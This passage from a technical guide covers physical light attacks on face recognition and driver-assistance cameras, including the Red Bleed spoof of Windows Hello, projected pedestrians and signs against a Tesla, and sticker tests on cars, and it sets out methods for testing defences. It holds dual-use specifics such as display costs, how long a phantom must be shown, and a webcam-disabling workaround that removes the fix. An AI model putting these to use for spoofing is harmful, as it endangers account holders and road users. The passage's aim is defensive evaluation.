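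The scanner could also check for an attack by comparing I₁ + I₃ with I₂ + I₄. Both sums should equal 2A, but in the attacked example they are 200 and 240. An attacker could keep the sums equal by projecting stripes that move in step with the scanner's. To counter this, the scanner could show its four patterns in a random order, which would make the sums disagree at most points unless the attacker followed the same order. This defense is based on a calculation for one type of scanner and has no published test against this attack. The experiments by Li and colleagues show that depth sensors can be attacked, but not how often an attack would succeed against a finished product such as a phone.

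### Windows Hello and the second camera

Microsoft changed Windows Hello, the sign-in system in Windows, after researchers fooled its face check. The Windows Hello camera module usually has a near-infrared lamp and camera, plus an ordinary colour camera. By default, the system used only the near-infrared camera to recognise faces, so people could sign in when it was dark or the colour camera was covered. This also blocked spoofs shown on phones and tablets, because the near-infrared camera doesn't pick up the pictures on their screens.

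That protection depended on nobody having a near-infrared display. Hu, Wang and Chang (2025), in *Red Bleed*, made one for less than $400 and played a video of the victim's face on it. They tested 22 volunteers on modules from HP, Dell and Lenovo, making 20 attempts per person on each module, and report that every attempt succeeded. The attacker needed physical access to the computer and a good near-infrared video of the victim. A still picture didn't work, which suggests the system was checking for movement. Video from a lower-resolution camera succeeded in only 55% of attempts on the Lenovo module.

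The team also generated near-infrared video from ordinary colour footage and tested it on the HP module. When they trained on nine matching pairs of colour and near-infrared pictures of the victim, the attack succeeded 97.73% of the time. The text of the paper also gives 97.93%, but ten failures in 440 attempts make 97.73%. All ten failures involved one volunteer, a white American, and the researchers suspect this was because their training faces were mostly Asian. With a single pair of pictures, success fell to 61.25%. Both versions needed at least one near-infrared picture of the victim, so photographs from social media were not enough by themselves.

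Windows Hello already had an optional setting, enhanced anti-spoofing, that used both cameras. Red Bleed failed when this setting was on because the near-infrared display showed no face to the colour camera. Hu and colleagues point out that the setting makes sign-in slower and less reliable in poor light.

The three researchers informed Microsoft in September 2024, and the company released a fix on 8 April 2025. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-26644, credits them with the finding. It rates the flaw "important", with a score of 5.1 out of 10, and lists no known use by attackers at the time. The advisory places the flaw in a general category for recognition systems that handle "adversarial input perturbations" badly. Red Bleed was a replay spoof in which the attacker showed the camera a fake face and did not change the light in the room,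 though the category might suggest altered lighting.

The fix made the second camera compulsory. In its notice for the Windows 11 update, Microsoft says that face sign-in now requires colour cameras to see a visible face, and that failure in low light or with a covered lens is a design change rather than a fault. Many users learned of this only when sign-in stopped working at night. heise's *Windows*, a German news report, complained that Microsoft had not explicitly linked the fix to these failures, which the notice now does.

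Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark* relays accounts from users who got around the change by disabling the colour webcam in Windows' device settings and signing in with infrared alone. Windows Latest (2025) found that this didn't work for everyone. heise noted that it also leaves the webcam unavailable for video calls, and that nobody could say how long Microsoft would allow it. None of these reports tests Red Bleed on a computer set up this way. If the system does fall back to infrared alone, disabling the webcam probably removes the protection too. An organisation that manages its own computers should check that staff can't disable the camera and still sign in by face.

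Microsoft has since dealt with the inconvenience by brightening the screen when the infrared camera can detect a face but the colour camera can't. Microsoft's *Low light sign-in for Windows Hello facial recognition* presents this feature, which is on by default, only as a source of light, not as an active check that measures the reflection.

Some of the coverage confused infrared pictures with depth measurements. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft has broken Windows Hello facial recognition* says that the system stores a 3D scan of the face, but a flat display could hardly have opened all three modules if they had measured depth. Hu and colleagues say that structured light, as in Apple's Face ID, or two cameras that recover depth would stop their attack, but both need more hardware. Microsoft could fix the problem with a software update because the colour camera was already there. An attacker may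 now try to show a convincing face to both the infrared and colour cameras, so a test of the new system should include such a fake.

### Projected pedestrians and road signs

Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) can also mistake projected or displayed images for real objects. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla Model X brake by projecting a pedestrian onto the road. A projected road sign made the Mobileye 630, an add-on warning device, issue false notifications. They also hid a stop sign in a few frames of an advertisement on a digital billboard, which caused the Tesla to stop in the middle of the road. The image had to appear for only about 0.4 seconds to fool the Tesla and an eighth of a second to fool the Mobileye, so a human driver could easily miss it.

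As with a printed face, making the recogniser less sensitive to lighting wouldn't help. The researchers suspected that the Tesla followed a cautious policy of reacting to objects in the camera image even when its other sensors detected nothing there. This policy is understandable for pedestrians, since failing to brake for a real one is far worse than braking for a projected one. But sudden braking also endangers the cars behind.

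Requiring an object to stay visible for longer would stop the briefest phantoms but slow the vehicle's reaction. At 50 km/h, waiting an extra half second means travelling another 7 metres. The longer wait also does nothing against a projector that stays on.

Nassi and colleagues instead proposed GhostBusters, which uses four small networks to judge whether a sign is real from the camera's pictures alone:

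- The light network looks for brightness that a sign wouldn't normally have.
- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for texture that doesn't fit a sign, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
- The depth network examines how things move between two successive frames.

A fifth network combines their conclusions. The team report that the system detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real sign.

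The depth network uses the way nearby things grow faster in the picture than distant ones as the car approaches. Suppose a real sign stands 20 metres ahead and a wall 30 metres ahead. After the car has driven 5 metres, the sign looks 33% larger and the wall 20% larger. A sign projected on the wall grows by 20%, like the bricks around it. But a real sign bolted to the wall also grows by 20%, which is one reason for using several networks.

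At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car advances 46 centimetres between frames, and a sign 45 pixels wide grows by about 1.1 pixels if it is 20 metres away and 0.7 if it is 30 metres away. Telling the two distances apart requires measuring differences of less than half a pixel with a camera on a vibrating car. Comparing frames further apart would make the difference clearer but delay the decision, and a phantom that lasts an eighth of a second appears in only about four frames.

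As a car approaches a pedestrian projected on the road, the figure grows faster in the camera image than a real person would. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the ground, the projection must stretch from 20 to 70 metres ahead to look like a one-metre-tall child standing 20 metres away. After the car advances 5 metres, the projected figure is 44% taller in the image, while a real child would be 33% taller. On a level road, the projection also stays below the horizon, whereas the head of a real adult taller than the camera's height appears above it.

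Nassi and colleagues developed and tested GhostBusters on road signs, so its 99.4% doesn't apply to pedestrians. They also tried adversarial attacks on it and argue that fooling all the networks at once is harder than fooling one. An attacker can still choose favorable conditions. A smooth white wall hides the texture clue, a projection where drivers expect a sign gets past the context network, and a dimmer projection reduces excess brightness. A defender should test these conditions together and count how many real signs the system rejects when they are wet, lit by headlights or fixed to walls.

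## Testing a defence with real lights and cameras

A defence that works on stored pictures may fail with real lights and cameras. LAMDA, for instance, was tested against shadows only on altered image files. Defenders will usually have to run the missing physical tests themselves. A good place to test is the staff entrance from the threat model, where an outsider in a dim porch tries to pass as an employee.

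### Fixing the rules and measuring ordinary accuracy

Before testing, the tester records the threat model, software version, camera settings and match threshold, and doesn't change them during the test. Otherwise, the tester might raise the threshold after a successful attack and report only the new result. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in products, also requires a fixed threshold throughout the test in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

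The tester also has to define an attempt in advance. At the porch, one attempt could be one visit of up to 30 seconds, which succeeds if the door opens. The definition must cover cases where the software finds no face, because that is a failure for an impersonator but a success for someone who wants to avoid recognition.

The tester next measures accuracy without any attack. Employees and strangers use the door in its normal lighting, by day and by night, once with the defence switched on and once with it off. A defence that rejected everyone would stop every attack, so the tester needs to know how many employees it turns away. If it cuts successful attacks from 40% to 10% but raises the rejection of employees from 2% to 15%, the operator may prefer to use a guard instead.

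### From simulated light to the deployed camera

Simulation can quickly search thousands of light patterns for a few dangerous ones. The program should add the attacker's light to the ambient light before it applies clipping, white balance and gamma, because a camera handles them in that order. A real lamp can do much less damage than the simulation predicts, as Zhang and colleagues found with their bulb, so the simulated success rate is only a guide to which patterns to test physically.

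The tester then shines the chosen patterns on a real face or object and records it with the site's camera, using the same lens, filter, automatic settings and image compression. A better camera may record a faint pattern that the deployed one would lose in noise, and a camera without the site's infrared filter may record light that the deployed one would block. The tester should measure the light on the face in lux, save the unprocessed frames if possible, and count every attempt, including those that went wrong. Mixing attack and control attempts in a random order prevents a gradual change in daylight from favouring either.

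Volunteers tire and move, so a mannequin is useful for setting up. Slides by Schuckers show a research team projecting faces onto a mannequin head and white 3D-printed masks under various lighting, and photographing them with a phone and a larger camera. But plastic doesn't scatter light as skin does, so the final tests need people. The lamps must then be safe for the eyes, and infrared needs particular care because people don't blink or look away from light they can't see.

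### A control with equally bright light

If a projected pattern stops the door system from recognising an employee, the pattern may have exploited a weakness in the network, or the projector may have dazzled the camera. To find out which, the tester repeats the attempts with equally bright, unoptimised light.

Two useful controls are uniform light with the same average brightness and colour as the attack pattern, and the pattern itself cut into tiles and shuffled. Shuffling keeps the bright spots and most of the sharp edges but destroys the design. The shuffled control matters because concentrated bright spots can saturate pixels that uniform light would not.

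The results might look like this, with invented numbers and 60 attempts in each row.

| Light on the volunteer | Not recognised as himself | Accepted as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Projector off | 2 | 0 |
| Even light | 21 | 0 |
| Shuffled pattern | 24 | 1 |
| Optimised pattern | 27 | 15 |

The optimised pattern (last row) succeeded in 45% of dodging attempts, and the shuffled pattern succeeded in 40%. That difference of three attempts in 60 could easily be chance, so brightness and contrast explain most of the dodging effect. Reporting only the last row would hide this. Impersonation is different, because only the optimised pattern succeeded more than once.

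Glare is still a threat, and an easier attack to carry out, since the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. Changing the exposure or refusing to decide on a saturated picture may deal with glare, but retraining the network against optimised patterns probably won't.

Published studies vary in how well they separate the effect of the light's shape from the effect of its brightness. VIPA's baseline was even grey light from the same projector, which is close to the right comparison. Kühr and colleagues compared their spinning infrared display with the same display with its LEDs off, which doesn't separate the two effects.

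### Varying the conditions

An attack that works at one distance may fail a metre further back, so the tester should vary the distance, the angle, the ambient light, the skin tone or surface material, and the exposure mode. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four distances, three angles, four light levels, three skin-tone groups and two exposure modes make 288 combinations. At 30 attempts each, that is 8,640 attempts.

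Changing one thing at a time from a reference condition needs only 12 conditions and 360 attempts. But this approach can miss combinations that are worse than any single change, such as a dark porch with automatic exposure, so the tester should use the simulation to choose a few combinations to add.

The FIDO Alliance groups skin tones into three bands of the ten-step Monk scale (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10). Its optional fairness check requires at least 245 people, and the system must reject fewer than 6% of genuine attempts in each band. The check doesn't compare how often attacks succeed in each band, so a tester has to measure that separately. The equivalent for road signs is to test both matte surfaces and the reflective sheeting used on real signs.

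### Letting an informed attacker try

The last stage is an adaptive attack. Someone who did not build the defence receives the code, the threshold and a description of every component, then optimises light patterns against the whole system, from the face detector to the final decision. The tester sets a limit in advance on working time, computer queries and physical rehearsals, because without one, a failed attack may reflect only a few hours of effort.

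The attacker should use more than one kind of search. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence values, from decision-based attacks, which use only its final answer. If a white-box search, which is guided by the model's gradients, fails but a decision-based one succeeds, the defence has probably distorted the gradients without removing the weakness.

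Another check is to let the attacker make the simulated projector as bright as they like and control every pixel. The attack's success rate should then approach 100%, because no recogniser can withstand such an attacker. If it stays low, the search for an attack is probably faulty.

The attacker develops light patterns on one set of volunteers, then tries the best ones on people who weren't involved in developing them. Only these final attempts count towards the success rate for impersonating or hiding a new person. If the threat model allows the attacker to rehearse on his own face, he may develop and test patterns on the same person, but the counted attempts must still be new. Whenever the defender changes the system in response, the attacker has to start this stage again.

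### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that 30 attempts all fail. If the true success rate per attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting the chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For n attempts, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible success rate |
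|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger tests, the rule of three gives nearly the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. A limit of 9.5% isn't very reassuring at a door that allows repeated tries, since at that rate an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting in over ten independent visits. One success in 30 attempts raises the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%.

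Video frames from one attempt are not independent, because the same person stands in the same light with the projector aimed the same way. Five ten-second clips, one per attempt, contain 1,500 frames at 30 frames a second. If the attack fails in every frame, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 0.2% when each frame is counted as a trial, but 45% when each attempt is.

Repeated attempts on the same person present a milder version of the problem. A rough correction divides the number of attempts by

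1 + (m − 1) r

where m is the number of attempts per person and r is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. Fifteen people with ten attempts each make 150 attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 27 independent ones, and a complete lack of successes allows a true rate of about 10% instead of 2%. The tester can't estimate r when every attempt fails, so it is safer to recruit more people than to repeat the attack on the same few.

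When some attempts succeed, resampling can account for repeated attempts. In the FIDO Alliance procedure for genuine users, a program draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, and then draws from each person's attempts. It calculates the error rate for each of at least 1,000 such samples and sets the upper limit at the value that 80% of those rates fall below. If the data contain no errors, every resample will also have none, so the procedure uses a version of the rule of three instead. At FIDO's 80% confidence level, the rule's numerator is 1.61 rather than 3, so the same result gives a lower upper limit than it would at 95%.

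### What the spoofing standard measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing spoof detection. It covers test methods, reporting and a classification of known attacks at the capture device, but not the design of particular defences or the assessment of a system's overall security (ISO/IEC, 2023). A claim that a product "conforms to ISO 30107-3" therefore describes how the product was tested, and the buyer still needs the results.

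The standard separates errors by the spoof detector from errors by the whole system.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | The share of spoofs of one kind that the detector classifies as genuine |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | The share of genuine users that the detector classifies as spoofs |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | The share of spoofs of one kind that the whole system accepts as the target |
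| FRR (false reject rate) | The share of genuine attempts that the whole system rejects |

A print may get past the detector and still fail to match, so IAPAR can be much lower than APCER. Results for each kind of spoof need to stay separate because an attacker will choose the one that works best. If nine kinds never succeed and one succeeds half the time, the average success rate of 5% understates the risk.

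ID R&D, a company that sells spoof detection, says that the 2023 edition made another measure, RIAPAR, compulsory. It is the sum of IAPAR and FRR, so a vendor can't get a good score with a detector that rejects nearly everyone. But the sum gives both errors equal weight. A system that accepts 6% of spoofs and rejects 1% of users has the same score as one that accepts 1% of spoofs and rejects 6% of users, although a bank is unlikely to consider them equivalent.

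### What FIDO certification adds

FIDO adds pass marks and a fixed minimum amount of testing. Its laboratories use 14 kinds of spoof. Six, such as a printed photograph, are simple. The other eight, such as a paper mask or a video of the victim, take more skill, and four of those must suit the technology under test. For each kind, the laboratory makes one spoof of each of 15 people and presents each one ten times, which gives 150 attempts per kind and 2,100 in total.

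| Certification | Most successes allowed |
|---|---|
| Sign-in component, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% for each kind (22 of 150) |
| Sign-in component, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% for each kind (10 of 150) |
| Remote face verification | 7% for each kind, and 4% over all kinds (84 of 2,100) |

These limits apply to the measured rate and don't allow for uncertainty. Even if all 150 attempts were independent, ten successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 11%. The program also leaves out expensive attacks such as silicone masks.

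The certificate is even less informative about strangers who make no effort to deceive the system. The FIDO Alliance warns that its false accept rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. The limits on that rate are also unclear in version 4.1. The summary table gives 1% for levels 1 and 2 and 0.01% for levels 1+ and 2+, but the text pairs the levels differently. The numbers of test subjects agree with the table. Biometric Update reports that version 5.0 will use more people in the Level 2 test of remote face verification and lower the limits for false accepts and false rejects.

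Laboratories also run tests outside FIDO. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes a "Level 2" test that uses five kinds of spoof, typically masks or 3D animation, and allows at most 1% of spoof attempts to succeed. For a whole system, the test uses six people and 300 attempts. Each kind of spoof gets 60 attempts, so even if none succeeds, the true success rate for any one kind could still be 4.9%.

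Neither ISO/IEC 30107-3 nor FIDO appears to require testing against manipulated lighting. The scope of the ISO standard doesn't list any attack that every test must include. FIDO's test varies the lighting only for genuine users, and it can leave out surroundings that only make the system reject more of these users. Its examples of face spoofs are prints, screens and masks. It mentions coloured light on the face only as a possible defence against injected video.

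A buyer can still ask for a test that includes manipulated lighting. The ISO definition of a presentation attack covers attempts to avoid recognition as well as impersonation, so it seems broad enough to include attackers who project light onto their own faces. In FIDO's testing, a printed face under a coloured lamp could be one of the four spoofs chosen to suit the technology, if the laboratory proposed it and FIDO approved it.

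### From the laboratory to a car on sale

Products contain parts that laboratory models lack, and these can change the result completely. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recogniser in real driving, but later work suggests that such attacks don't work on most other systems.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested sticker attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The stickers were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, so the results are only indirect evidence about light. The team reproduced three published attacks and designed each against two public models. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, model,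 car and sign.

The attack succeeded on all three drives in two of the 30 combinations and failed on all three in the rest. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies transferred their attacks from one laboratory model to another.

The test had good controls. Every car read every unaltered sign correctly. The team also checked that their copies of the attacks worked on the kind of model the original researchers had designed them for, with success rates of 60.5% to 98.7%. Without that check, the attacks might have failed on the road only because the copies were poor. The team measured the daylight, which stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. But three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so the study can't rule out an occasional success in any single combination.

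The researchers think that part of the explanation is memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed during every interval long enough for the car to detect it. If the attack hides the sign with probability f in each of m intervals, and the intervals are independent, the chances of success for the whole approach are

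hiding a real sign: fᵐ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and five intervals, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a false-sign attack succeeds 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to measurements on laboratory models, the white-box success rates of hiding attacks fell from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that had no memory for signs also resisted every attack. The formula probably also exaggerates the effect. A sticker that hides a sign in one second is likely to hide it in the next, so the intervals, like video frames, are not independent.

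The low driving speed may also have favoured the cars. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, so the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 at 30 mph. If an attack hid the sign in 90% of one-second intervals, its chance of success under the formula would be 9% at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Testers should therefore drive at realistic speeds on a closed track, or at least calculate how the slow speed affects the result.

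A car's memory of the signs it has detected can weaken some light attacks and strengthen others. An infrared display that hides a sign from 20 metres away but not from 5 would fail against a car that detects the sign up close and remembers it. But a sign projected for a second could stay in the car's memory after the projector is turned off.

There seems to be no broad survey of commercial face systems under manipulated light. The published tests each cover one or a few products. Examples include Nguyen and colleagues' projections against one commercial recogniser and the infrared video that fooled Windows Hello. An optional setting stopped the Windows Hello attack, so testers should use the settings that customers actually have and record them.

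### Making test lighting from photographs

Setting up hundreds of lamp positions by hand is slow. Because light is additive, a tester can photograph an object under a few lamps and calculate how it would look under mixtures of their light. *RoboLight* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots that pick up objects.

They built a curtained box with eight coloured bulbs that a computer controls separately. A robot repeated the same movements under different colours, directions and strengths of light, which produced 2,800 recordings. Blending pairs of recordings frame by frame, in steps of 1%, gave another 196,000:

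new frame = λ × frame under light 1 + (1 − λ) × frame under light 2

Here λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. The blending has to use the sensor's raw readings, before gamma correction. If a point reads 0.05 under one lamp and 0.80 under another, an equal blend is 0.425, which becomes 0.68 after gamma correction with an exponent of 1/2.2. Blending the gamma-corrected images instead would average 0.26 and 0.90 to get 0.58, which is too dark. Jin and colleagues saw the same kind of error when they averaged ordinary image files, while their raw blends closely matched real photographs.

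They also trained some robots on blended recordings and others on real recordings made under the same light. In 20 attempts at each of three tasks, the robots trained on real recordings succeeded 14, 19 and 7 times, and those trained on blends succeeded 13, 16 and 5 times. The robots trained on blends did slightly worse on every task, but 20 attempts per task are too few to show whether the difference is real.

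RoboLight contains cubes, doughnut shapes and shiny objects, with no faces or road signs, so a tester would borrow the method rather than the pictures. For the porch, the tester could photograph a volunteer under each of eight lamps in red, green and blue, plus one frame D with all the lamps off. Any mixture of the lamps is then

I = D + w₁(I₁ − D) + … + w₂₄(I₂₄ − D)

where I₁ to I₂₄ are the 24 photographs and each weight w sets the strength of one lamp in one colour. Subtracting D keeps the porch light and the sensor's fixed offset from entering the sum 24 times. A computer can then search the 24 weights for the mixture that does most harm, and the tester can set the real lamps to match. To include simple projected patterns, the tester would photograph each square of a coarse projected grid in the same way.

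Calculated mixtures leave out several things that a physical test includes:

- A lamp in a new position, or a pattern finer than the photographed grid, is not a mixture of the existing photographs.
- A pixel that clipped in one photograph has the wrong value in every mixture that uses it.
- The noise differs from that of a single exposure, which matters most in dark areas.
- Automatic exposure and white balance would respond to the new light, so the program has to imitate them.
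- Flicker, rolling-shutter stripes and infrared light don't appear unless the tester photographs them separately.
- People squint and turn away from a bright lamp, and a calculated picture keeps the expression from the original.

Movement between photographs also causes problems. Jin and colleagues had to check recordings by hand because a slight shift in an object's position could misalign them. This is more likely with faces, which are harder to keep still than an object such as a cube.

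### Checklist for a published claim

| What to look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Real light on a real object, recorded by a camera | The result covers altered image files only |
| Distance, ambient light in lux and exposure settings | Nobody can tell whether the result applies to another site |
| Errors with no attack, with the defence on and off | The defence may work by rejecting everyone |
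| Equally bright light that nobody optimised | The attack may be ordinary glare |
| An attacker who knew the defence and had a stated budget | The success rate is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve |
| Proof that a failed attack works on its original target | The attack may have been a poor copy |
| A threshold chosen before the test | The team may have picked the threshold that gave the best result |
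| Numbers of people, objects and separate attempts | Treat all frames from one clip as one attempt and recalculate the limit |
| Results for each kind of attack and each group of people | An average may hide an attack that usually works |
| The complete product with its normal settings | Memory, retries or a second camera may change the result in either direction |
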